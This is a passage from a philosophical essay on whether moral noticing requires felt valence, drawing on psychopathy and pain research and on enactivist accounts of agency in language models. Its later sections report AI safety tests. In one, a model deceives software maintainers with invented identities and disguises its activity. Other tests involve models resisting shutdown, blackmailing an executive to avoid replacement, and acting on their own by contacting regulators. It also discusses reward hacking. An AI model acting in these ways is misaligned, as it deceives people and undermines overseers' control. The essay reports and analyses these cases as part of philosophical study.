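*Psychopaths and blame* describes a task, first used with children, that tests whether people distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. Children as young as three think that talking in class, a conventional wrong, is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair, a moral wrong, is not. James Blair gave the task to a small sample of psychopaths, who tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed them. On one interpretation, they did not distinguish the two kinds of wrong because they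 lacked empathy with victims, and so could not see what made hair-pulling different.

Blair's participants treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. This error is odd, because someone who saw hair-pulling as just another broken rule should instead think that permission makes it all right. Offenders who wanted to seem reformed might give the same answers Blair's participants did.

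Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore changed the task. They had 109 incarcerated offenders sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so the offenders could no longer look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

The null result for the total score doesn't rule out an effect of callousness in particular, and the results for the narrower components don't settle the question. The forced choice also made the task easier in one respect, because it showed the offenders that there was a distinction to draw. Still, if a lifelong lack of concern prevented people from learning which wrongs are moral, the most psychopathic offenders should have been clearly worse at sorting them.

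Studies with other tasks have mostly found weak connections between psychopathy and moral judgment. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) report that their earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of 0.10 between psychopathy and measures of moral reasoning, and of 0.16 between psychopathy and answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Even at the larger figure, psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Most research in this area relies on a checklist that scores past antisocial behaviour, which should, if anything, make psychopaths look worse.

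Marshall and colleagues also tested 191 undergraduates, who were already part of the meta-analysis and so don't provide independent confirmation. The students read stories such as one about a man who could steal an expensive drug for his sick wife, then ranked reasons for and against stealing it. Coldheartedness was practically unrelated to the quality of their reasoning (−0.08). A scale measuring a selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitude to others was more strongly related to it (−0.29). The students' answers to the sacrificial dilemmas were not very consistent with one another, so those dilemmas may have been too imprecise a measure to detect a modest effect.

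*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a study of American online workers in which researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to be associated with differences in both personal standards and the understanding of society's standards. This complicates the popular explanation that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* attributes a similar explanation to Maaike Cima and colleagues, who found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas the same way as other offenders and healthy people.

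*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* raises the deeper worry that people may be able to answer standard dilemmas from general knowledge, because these dilemmas test abstract principles. The study separated physical harm from emotional distress and found that people with more psychopathic traits judged causing fear differently than people with fewer. Someone can know that pushing a man off a bridge kills him without having felt anything for anybody, but recognising that a remark would frighten him may require some feeling for others.

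In all these tasks, researchers present an act and then ask about it. A man who can classify hair-pulling as a moral violation and talking in class as a conventional one may still not notice, at a crowded party, that his jokes are frightening someone. The psychopathy research therefore counts against the view that people need ordinary sympathetic feeling to learn moral categories, but it provides less evidence about how they learn to notice what matters morally.

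### Judging a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If people had to have felt something to recognise it in others, these people should be unable to recognise pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared such patients with people who could feel pain. Neurocritic reports in a blog post about the experiment, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), that there were twelve patients. None of them had grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

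The patients rated how much other people would suffer in situations described in words, from a mosquito bite to dental drilling without an anaesthetic. Their ratings did not differ from those of the comparison group. They were also about as ready as that group to infer pain from people's faces.

They then watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining his ankle. The clips left out the victims' faces and cries. This time the patients rated the pain lower on average than the comparison group did, and their ratings varied more. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

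The clips are the closest thing in this literature to a test of noticing. Someone reading a description of dental drilling already knows what to think about, and someone who sees a grimace can tell from it that the person is in pain. But when a colleague quietly shuts her hand in a drawer and keeps smiling, an observer has to recognize from the event itself that it hurt. People who have hurt themselves before are apparently better at this.

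Some patients did much better than others. Those with a stronger tendency to share other people's emotions attributed more pain to the people in the clips and in the pictures of faces. The comparison group showed no such relation. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't need normal experience of pain to recognise and share it in others, but that those without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they have enough empathy to compensate. The study had only twelve patients, so the strength of the relation between empathy and attributed pain is quite uncertain.

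A later brain-imaging study by Danziger's group supports the idea of compensation. According to *Walking a fine line*, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond to the unpleasant side of pain, were active in both groups as they watched others in pain. The British Psychological Society reports that higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline regions involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients.

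This weakens the learning reading if that reading requires a perceiver to have had the very feeling in question. It doesn't show that valence is unnecessary, because the patients relied on empathy instead of pain, and empathy is also a kind of valence, since it involves being affected. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a book extract, describes a man called Paul who has never felt pain and says he has "a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain". As a child, he once broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner. He felt no pain, but he was obviously frustrated.

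The video experiment doesn't show whether being bothered is how people see that an accident hurts, as constitution holds, or a result of seeing the pain. The patients both saw less pain and felt less bothered by it, and the two should decline together in either case.

### Anxiety and the sense of one's own body

Interoception is the sensing of what happens inside one's own body, such as a heartbeat or an empty stomach. It should interest enactivists because it tracks the living body, whose continuation they take to be the basic source of value. If moral noticing drew on interoception, people with weaker interoception might respond less to others.

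*How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* describes a man with a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings. He felt less sadness and discomfort than comparison participants when he saw people deliberately hurt someone. He also had more trouble telling whether harmless acts were intentional. The paper describes only one patient, so his lack of bodily feeling and his reduced distress may be unrelated.

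More recent work on spinal cord injury has the same difficulty. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (August 2025) links altered responses to other people's pain with both chronic pain and the loss of connection between brain and body. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms might explain its results.

*The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* (2026) points out that "interoception" covers different abilities, such as counting one's heartbeats accurately and paying attention to one's body. Someone can pay a lot of attention to their body and still sense it poorly. Measures of these abilities often diverge and relate differently to emotion. An enactivist would have to say which ability moral noticing is supposed to rely on.

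A perceiver's own stake can also interfere with moral perception. *Moral judgement under induced anxiety* (2025) reports that people under threat of an electric shock became less sensitive to immoral acts, although many psychologists would have expected anxiety to intensify their moral reactions. The threat surely gave participants more at stake, and this seems to have made them worse at the task. Varela's man hurrying back for his wallet has the same problem. So even if noticing requires some valence, more of it doesn't necessarily help, and it may matter a good deal whether the valence concerns oneself or the other person.

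*Automatic detection of moral information* (2026) argues that researchers can study early moral processing better with tasks that don't ask for moral judgements. Such tasks should be closer to spontaneous noticing. Earlier research mostly used explicitly moral tasks. In one of these, Keith Yoder and Jean Decety found that early components of the brain's response already distinguished good acts from bad ones. That speed fits Ana's immediate reaction to the joke, although nobody had asked her to judge it. But a response can be fast without the person feeling anything, so early brain activity doesn't establish that valence is part of what noticing is.

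### Everyone in these studies is alive

None of the participants lacked valence. The adults with ventromedial damage got angry about unfair offers, and Paul wanted his crisps. Even specific feelings can survive extensive brain damage. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) found that pain still had an emotional character for a man who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, regions that researchers had associated with the emotional side of pain.

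Research on impaired emotion compares people who differ in what they feel, but all of them are precarious living systems. It can therefore show what feelings contribute to moral perception, but not whether moral perception requires precarious life. This would be true even if researchers found someone with no feelings at all, because his cells would still have to repair themselves, and food and poison would still be good and bad for him in the enactive sense.

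The same limit applies to favourable results. Even if everybody who lacked compassion failed to notice what matters morally, this would show only that people need compassion to notice it, not that compassion requires a self-maintaining body. The patients who kept their self-concern but lost much of their concern for others also suggest that the relation between the two kinds of concern is not simple.

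The learning reading has the best support in its modest form, which says that people ordinarily acquire moral understanding with the help of social feeling. The main evidence comes from people who suffered brain damage early in life, although the samples are tiny and the damage also affected other kinds of learning. The stronger claim, that a perceiver must have had the matching feeling, looks wrong for pain. It is also doubtful for moral categories, because psychopathic offenders can classify wrongs.

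People with blunted social emotions still reject obvious wrongs, which weakens the constitution view as an account of all moral judgement. As a claim about noticing alone, the view remains largely untested. The results from the accident videos fit it, but they fit equally well with the view that noticing produces the feeling. The maintenance view has little support. What adult patients remember is evidence against it as a claim about knowledge, but each patient was tested in only one session, so the results can't show whether noticing decays over time.

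None of this research bears on the origin reading or on the claim that noticing requires precarious life. Evidence about that claim would have to come from a perceiver that was not alive, or from an argument that no such perceiver could exist.

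## Whether trained models have a counterpart to sense-making

Language models are the obvious candidates for perceivers that aren't alive. A model given an account of Ana's lunch may well pick out the woman who stopped talking. Enactivists who have written about such models deny that this is sense-making, based on an account of agency that predates the technology.

### Three conditions for agency

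*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares definitions of "agent" from robotics, artificial intelligence and biology. It finds that most of them describe a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper turns this description into three conditions for agency.

*Individuality* requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are bolted together, but Barandiaran and colleagues think its identity still depends on what an observer or designer finds useful. They also argue that not everything can get its identity from an observer, because each observer would then need another, without end. So some systems must mark themselves off, as a cell does when it makes its own membrane.

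*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of what it does. One might look for the source in whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses little of its own and lets the wind carry it. Measures of statistical influence don't settle the matter either, since someone diving off a cliff follows nearly the same path as someone falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at which side changes the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other:

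d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

These equations treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for a certain stretch of time:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *p* consists of some of the conditions in *Q*, and the system's own state changes them. The diver's muscles move her off the rock, which changes one of these conditions, and gravity then pulls her down.

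*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its interactions by a standard that comes from its own organisation and that it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, so that law isn't such a standard. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions because they aren't regulated by anything she needs or wants.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases, and only the bacterium meets all of them.

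| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis helps the cell |
| A person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

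Living things can meet the conditions, but Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life isn't necessary for agency. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the conditions don't mention being alive and uses them to argue that some systems that include people as parts can be autonomous agents. The fact that a language model isn't an organism therefore doesn't settle whether it is an agent, which depends on how it works.

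### How a language model measures up

A language model turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Engineers start with random parameters and feed in the beginning of a sentence from the training data, such as "Elephants don't play". If the next word in the data is "chess", they calculate the loss, which measures how far the model's probability for "chess" was from 1. An algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the engineers repeat this for an enormous amount of text. Later they usually train the model further on ratings of its answers from people or other models.

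In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) have trouble saying what would count as the individual in a trained model. It might be the parameters, but these are only a set of operations to apply to an input. The other candidates are the text being processed, which comes partly from the user, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. People keep all three in existence, and none of them maintains the others. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model isn't the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it.

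That last point holds for a finished model but less well for one in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the ratings change the parameters, so what the model did earlier shapes what it does later. Many training procedures also shrink the parameters slightly at every step, so a pattern fades unless the data keep supporting it. This is rather like Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot, whose habits faded unless it repeated them. But the training algorithm and the scoring procedure don't depend on the model, and the fading stops when training ends, so a finished model can sit on a disk for ten years unchanged.

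Barandiaran and Almendros also hold that a model has no norms of its own. They call the loss function "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". People choose what the loss measures, and the model doesn't use it when producing an answer. More importantly, a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way runs out of food, whereas giving bad advice has no effect on a model's ability to answer the next question.

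Barandiaran and Almendros offer as further evidence that models don't notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. This is no longer a good argument. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often abandon a step without being asked, and Barandiaran and Almendros note that engineers now build in such self-evaluation. If the octopus corrects itself when it tries twisting the lid after pulling, it is hard to deny that a model does so when it rewrites code after an error message. The better argument is that the octopus may go hungry if the jar stays shut, while the model faces no comparable consequence if the code fails.

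Barandiaran and Almendros describe what models do as *purpose-structured* rather than *purposeful* activity. People write most texts for a purpose, and a model trained on these texts produces output with the same structure, including plans, steps and checks. Later training also makes the output "purpose-bounded", which means that it mostly stays within limits people find acceptable. In purposeful activity, an agent's concern for reaching the goal guides what it does throughout. A printed recipe is purpose-structured, since every step is there to make the cake, but it isn't purposeful, since the page has no concern for whether the cake gets made. A language model, which Barandiaran and Almendros call a "library-that-talks", is far more useful than a page because it can also change the recipe when the cook says there are no eggs.

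Interactional asymmetry is the condition that models come closest to meeting. A bare model runs only when prompted and stops after responding. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. But each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly sets the conditions under which it continues. Engineers extend this with memory files, planning, self-evaluation, tools such as web browsers, and exchanges with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model follows a course set by its prompt but, with these additions, can partly change what shapes that course.

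The additions contribute much less to individuality and normativity. An agent may keep notes on a project for months, but the notes don't maintain the agent, and it can still run normally after somebody deletes them.

Recent agents can also be very persistent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test, disclosed by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the maintainers of some software, invented several identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Such persistence shows that a system's behaviour is organised around an outcome, but it becomes concern for a self only if the system's continuation depends on what it does and it regulates its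 behaviour accordingly.

Some models also resist replacement or shutdown in tests. This looks more like self-concern, but a model may resist because it must be running to finish its task. A chess program similarly protects its king in order to win, though losing the game does the program no harm.

### Who does the work in a conversation

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that people speak because something is unresolved between them, such as an awkward silence or a job interview that is going badly. Each remark eases one tension and creates others, which keeps the conversation going. They conclude that using language requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, and that models have none of these.

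Birhane and McGann compare talking to a model with playing a video game that creates new terrain wherever the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but the surfaces blur up close because there is nothing more to see. They infer that a model's output has no reliable relation to the real world. That conclusion was too strong for the chatbots of 2023, and it fits agents with tools even less well. A model that looks up particular people and adapts its messages to them is dealing with something outside its own text. Their point that nothing presses a model to speak is harder to answer.

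In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) examine what happens to a person who talks with a chatbot. Participatory sense-making requires two autonomous partners, so on their view these conversations don't qualify. But they don't consider a chatbot just another tool either, because people respond to it much as they would to someone else, and talking to it can change them.

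Cuffari and colleagues use the example of a man who tells a friend about the same problem for the eleventh time. The friend may be tired of it, or worried that he can't stop thinking about it, and may look for a way to say so without hurting him. A chatbot can respond to the eleventh account in the same tone as the first. They call what is missing "friction" and suggest that its absence leaves the user with more work. They cite an analysis by Marlou Rasenberg and colleagues of real conversations with ChatGPT, in which some users began by saying what was coming, for instance that they would supply some files. A human listener would have waited, but the model immediately produced a long, useless answer, and the users had to start again. They also cite a study of 96 conversations, which found that users worked around inconsistent or off-topic replies.

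Cuffari and colleagues call a person's exchange with a model *susceptive* sense-making, from the Latin for taking something up. The person takes up the whole meaning, because only she "has a stake, a body, a history, a becoming", whereas two people talking each contribute part of a meaning that neither owns.

The uneven work isn't good evidence for this difference in stakes. A colleague who always answers too soon also leaves others to repair the conversation, and he has plenty at stake. Developers can train a model to wait for the files, or to tell a user gently that he has told this story ten times before. The friend's tiredness shows most clearly what he has and the model lacks, since he has to get up in the morning. But his worry is about the other man. An enactivist would have to show that only someone who can get tired can worry in this way, and the friend's case doesn't show it.

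### A robot with a built-in value signal

Developers often give an artificial system values by having it maximise a score. In "Horizons for the Enactive Mind", Di Paolo and colleagues report two simulations that show how this can go wrong.

Their simulated robot had two wheels and two light sensors that could only be on or off. An evolutionary algorithm produced a small neural network that steered the robot toward a series of lights and produced a signal that rose as the robot got closer. The signal was surprisingly accurate, considering how little the sensors registered. But the researchers examined the three neurons that produced it and found that the signal rose when the left sensor was on and fell when the right one was on, which seems to have nothing to do with distance.

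The explanation lay in how the robot moved. It turned right until it detected the light, then approached with its left sensor detecting the light constantly and its right sensor detecting it intermittently. As the robot got closer, the right sensor detected the light for shorter and shorter periods. Once it arrived, it circled the light with only the left sensor detecting it. The signal therefore measured success only for a robot that moved this way.

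In the second simulation, the researchers let the connections between sensors and wheels change to maximise the signal. The robot soon got worse at finding lights. It ended up moving in a large circle that avoided the light, which produced an excellent score by keeping the left sensor on and the right one off. Each change in behaviour had altered what the signal stood for, which Di Paolo and colleagues call *semantic drift*.

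Something similar can happen when engineers train a language model on human preferences. They often have people compare answers from an earlier version of the model, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's ratings can keep rising after people have stopped finding the answers better. Engineers therefore penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that a value signal can keep its meaning if the system's behaviour stays within a limited range. Their robot illustrates a danger in using reward signals but doesn't show that they can't work.

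Enactivists also argue more generally against locating value in a built-in signal. Suppose a mutation made an animal's nervous system register poison as good. The animal would seek out poison and die, because poison would still be bad for it. What is good for the animal depends on the whole animal, so a signal inside it can be wrong about what is good for it.

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows the corresponding case for a language model. As Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they were training a model on human ratings when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep while the model trained, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished.

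The result was a disaster by the researchers' standards, but the model was in no worse condition than one trained with the right sign. It still wrote fluent English and would have continued to do so indefinitely. The poisoned animal has an interest that its value signal misrepresents, but it's hard to identify any interest of the model's that the reversed reward misrepresented. This is probably the best reason for calling a model's loss or reward extrinsic. Moving the scoring procedure inside the model wouldn't make it intrinsic, since Barandiaran and colleagues count a subsystem as an external constraint if it enforces a fixed norm regardless of the agent's own condition.

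### Training, evolution and agents that pay for themselves

If norms can come from a history of selection, as Millikan holds, training might supply them. Training favours changes to the parameters because they lower the loss, even though it doesn't breed successive generations. Suppose part of a model responds to cruelty in a text because doing so lowered the loss during training. One could then say that this part is supposed to respond to cruelty, and that it malfunctions when it fails to detect cruelty in a clever paraphrase.

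Training does seem to give a model's parts functions, but that doesn't make anything good or bad for the model. What counts as working properly also depends on what training rewarded, which may have been giving answers that raters liked. If raters prefer reassurance, a model that soothes someone who should be alarmed is doing what its training selected it to do. So training doesn't guarantee that noticing what matters is one of the functions it produces.

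On the enactive account, a system with intrinsic norms must now depend on its own activity, but it need not have made itself from nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues grant that an agent's evolution and development may depend heavily on others. A defender of models might still object that natural selection shaped organisms from outside, so it may seem unfair to dismiss a model's norms because they came from its developers. Barandiaran and Almendros invite this objection when they contrast a model's externally defined loss with intrinsic norms. But a bacterium depends on its own activity however it arose, and so would a copy of one that formed by accident. A model that formed by accident would still need somebody to run it, and it would be none the worse if nobody did.

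This answer has a drawback for enactivists, because it means they can't disqualify a system on the basis of its origin. Suppose an agent takes paid work over the internet and spends the income renting the server it runs on. If it stops earning, the rental lapses and the agent stops running, which leaves it unable to earn. A scientist who mapped how these processes depend on each other would find a closed loop in which each runs down without the others. If the agent also took on more work whenever its balance was falling, it would come close to meeting the 2009 definition of an agent, which requires a system's regulation to help maintain some of its own processes.

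An enactivist could object that the server's chips would survive the agent's bankruptcy, like the transistors in Nave's control centre, and that somebody with a copy of the parameters could restart the agent. The norm would also still come from outside if somebody had instructed the agent to stay solvent. These objections are reasonable, but they concern how people build and run such agents, and people could do so differently. The conclusion that models lack individuality and norms therefore applies to how they are built and run now, and the 2009 definition doesn't imply that they will always lack them.

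It also matters which system one takes to be maintaining itself. A company keeps a model running because customers pay for it, and customers pay because the model works. If Tomczyk is right that systems with human parts can be autonomous agents, the self-maintaining individual may be the company, with the model as one of its parts. What is good for the company would then not necessarily be good for the model, just as a tadpole's development into a frog is good for the animal but destroys its tail.

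Even the agent that rents its own server would have a stake only in staying solvent. Its customers' troubles would matter to it only if they affected its solvency, much as the workers' exhaustion mattered to the fruit farmer.

### Judging a case and noticing one

Most research on morality in language models presents a case and asks for a verdict, and the results suggest that these verdicts are less stable than they look. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small changes to the wording made little difference. But the models changed whom they blamed when a story was retold from another person's point of view, or when the researchers changed how they asked for the answer, such as whether the verdict came before the explanation. Neither change added any moral evidence. Most of the instability was in borderline cases.

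*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that morally irrelevant material in a prompt could change a model's judgement, and in several cases led to immoral behaviour. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular linguistic cues but hardly change their judgements where people change theirs considerably. It concludes that the models respond to prominent wording and have no deep grasp of moral values.

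People's verdicts also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. Such instability therefore doesn't show that a system lacks moral sensitivity. Stronger evidence is that different things influence models' and people's verdicts, which suggests that models sometimes respond to the wording of a case when people respond to the situation it describes.

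At lunch, Ana noticed something that nobody had asked her about, and none of these experiments tests that. Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Discerning What Matters*. They compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, testing whether each could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, and recognise when information was missing. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard vignettes. But when Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

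The standard vignettes, like the scenarios that patients with brain damage read, already single out much of what matters morally. But a model may also fail on a cluttered story for other reasons, such as being generally poor at ignoring irrelevant details. And Kilov and colleagues still asked for a moral assessment, so the models had a cue to look for something morally relevant.

An example in Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) is closer still. The model was working as an agent for a fictional drug company, with access to documents and email. Nobody asked it whether anything was wrong, but the documents showed that the company planned to falsify clinical trial safety data, and the model wrote to the regulators. Its instructions to act boldly in the service of values such as integrity and public welfare were a broad hint, but the model still had to find the fraud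 and treat it as calling for a response.

The example doesn't show how reliably a model would do this in ordinary work, where the instructions contain nothing about conscience. Falsified safety data is also an easy case, because many news stories and court judgments describe such fraud as scandalous. It is much harder to notice a colleague starting to tidy her tray, and someone writing the scene down would probably mention the tray only after noticing it.

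### Representations of emotion inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for something like valence, as Anthropic's interpretability team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The team had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion. These patterns also appeared when the model processed new texts where the emotion was relevant, and they differed largely in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was.

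The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns while the model was working. In one test, an early version of the model played a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 22 per cent of runs, the model blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail more frequent, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less frequent. The patterns therefore affect the model's behaviour as well as reflecting the emotional tone of a text.

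The researchers call these "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything. For the enactive argument, it matters whose well-being the patterns concern. The researchers report that the patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. When the model writes about a frightened character, the pattern for fear is active, and it subsides when the story moves on. Unlike a bacterium's metabolism, the patterns don't seem to track how the system they belong to is doing over time.

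This makes them poor evidence that the model has valence of its own. But they may be fairly good evidence that it is sensitive to how things are for someone else, since a pattern that tracks a character's fear is at least a step toward this. Such sensitivity isn't yet concern, as the example of the widow's visitor showed. And when the model played a desperate character in the story, the pattern for desperation made it treat the executive worse.

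### Salience borrowed from people with something to lose

Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a language model can organise words around mothers, mice or forests only through the traces people have left in texts. In their account, a text borrows its meaning from its author, and a model's output borrows its meaning from many such texts. When the model then works from its own notes, the meaning is third-hand.

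A model's sensitivity to what matters morally could be borrowed in the same way. People who have written about being humiliated, or about watching it happen, tend to mention the silence after the joke. A model trained on this writing can learn that the silence matters. This fits the origin reading, which requires valence somewhere but not in the perceiver.

A nautical chart works somewhat like this. It marks a rock because ships struck it or sailors feared they would. An autopilot that follows the chart keeps clear of the rock, although it can't drown. The rock seems to be on the autopilot's route map even though the autopilot isn't afraid of it. So borrowed salience can guide a system well, but the system can also be wrong, because the rock's position doesn't depend on the chart.

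But a model's training texts leave out what nobody wrote down. They also contain more from some people than from others, and much of the material about a group may come from outsiders. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agreement with a Western, English-speaking moral consensus isn't the same as moral competence across cultures, and reports that models' moral judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. A model that learned about hand-flapping from observers who took it for a symptom would have picked up their misunderstanding along with whatever they got right.

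What a model has learned about language can also go out of date as people change how they use words. Birhane and McGann discuss "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people invent to get past automatic moderation online. Someone may write "unalive" because a post containing the word "suicide" might be removed. The people who first did this had something urgent to say and reason to fear losing the means to say it. A model can learn the word only after people with that need have invented it and enough of them have used it.

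People also learn most of their moral sensitivity from others. Ana may never have had a child to collect at five, and perhaps she learned to notice such silences from her mother or from novels. An apprentice architect learns what to notice about doors from the people he works with. So a model's sensitivity isn't fake merely because it came from others.

Ana can also check what she reads against her own experience. If a book told her that people enjoy being teased about their families, she might recall an evening when she didn't. The evidence from patients who don't feel pain suggests that such experience helps but that other capacities can partly replace it. A model can check one text against another, and it has far more texts than Ana does. It can also use what a person tells it, which may be the best check available to anyone. If a model has never suffered, it has less to go on, but the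 evidence so far doesn't rule out its learning the same thing from those who have.

What Ana notices also holds her attention. She no longer finds the joke funny, and she may still be thinking about the woman on the way home. A model can keep returning to someone's trouble if its instructions or training lead it to, but the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly subsided when the text moved on. An enactivist would say the difference is that Ana has something at stake. But Ana must keep thinking about the woman largely out of concern for the woman, and the enactive account of valence doesn't explain that concern either.

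A trained model's borrowed sensitivity also depends on people continuing to correct it. An autistic woman can tell a chatbot that she flaps her hands when she is happy, and the chatbot can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. Unless it stores what she said or its developers train it on her words, the next autistic user who does the same will have to explain it too.

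## Artificial agents built to have something at stake

Enactivists deny that a language model has anything to lose, but some researchers have tried to build machines that have something to lose. In 1948, W. Ross Ashby, whose essential variables Di Paolo later used to define adaptivity, presented a device called the homeostat. It had four connected electrical units, each with a needle on a pivot. A needle's position determined the current that its unit sent to the others, so when one needle moved, the rest usually moved too. If a needle swung beyond a set limit, a switch in its unit kept changing the unit's settings at random until the needle stayed within bounds. If Ashby reversed a connection between two units, the needles would swing about for a while, and then the homeostat would settle again with new settings.

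Ashby's homeostat goes through settings until its needles stay where they should, without diagnosing what has gone wrong. Ashby called this ultrastability.

### A robot with its eyes swapped

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applies Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that steers toward lights. A network of artificial neurons controls the robot, and a neuron's connections change only when its activity goes outside certain bounds. Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to select robots that could find a long series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds.

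He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. A light on the left now registered on the right, and the robots could no longer approach it. In most cases this failure also drove neurons out of bounds, so their connections started to change. After a long time, the robots approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

The robots received no signal that they were missing the lights. They recovered because missing the lights had pushed their neurons out of bounds. It had this effect only because the evolutionary algorithm had selected both for reaching lights and for keeping neurons within bounds. When its neurons stayed within bounds, a robot could fail to reach any lights and have no internal cause to change.

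Whether anything is at stake for such a machine depends partly on whether the variable it protects marks a real limit of its existence or only one that a designer declared. The neurons in Di Paolo's robot keep working when they are out of bounds, so its limits are only declared. It also matters whether the machine produces what it protects, as a cell produces its membrane. The robot's neurons alter one another's connections, but they don't make or repair one another. If a machine helps another, a further question is whether the other's condition matters to it or whether somebody has simply wired that condition into its own. This question doesn't apply to Di Paolo's robot, because it has no other machine to help.

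### Two requirements for enactive AI

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to their surroundings without a central model of the world. *The Embodied Mind* described his work as "a fully enactive approach to AI", but Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, doubt that many researchers would still call it that. They ask how something could be significant from the machine's own perspective, not just its designer's. When a robot has a body, its movements affect what it senses next. Froese and Ziemke think this loop is necessary but not sufficient, although many people had hoped that giving AI a body would be enough. A robot vacuum cleaner has such a loop, but falling downstairs would matter only to its owner.

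Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements, adaptivity and constitutive autonomy. The second means that the system must produce and sustain itself as an individual. They address these requirements to researchers who build machines to understand living minds, and grant that an engineer who wants a useful robot may not need either.

Di Paolo's robot doesn't meet the requirement of constitutive autonomy, because its body and neurons would exist whatever it did. It comes closer to adaptivity, since it registers a change in its own condition and alters its behaviour as a result. However, Di Paolo's 2005 definition of adaptivity requires a system to turn back before it reaches a limit, and the robot's connections change only after a neuron has crossed one. The neurons' bounds can't be treated as warning lines, because there is no real limit beyond them.

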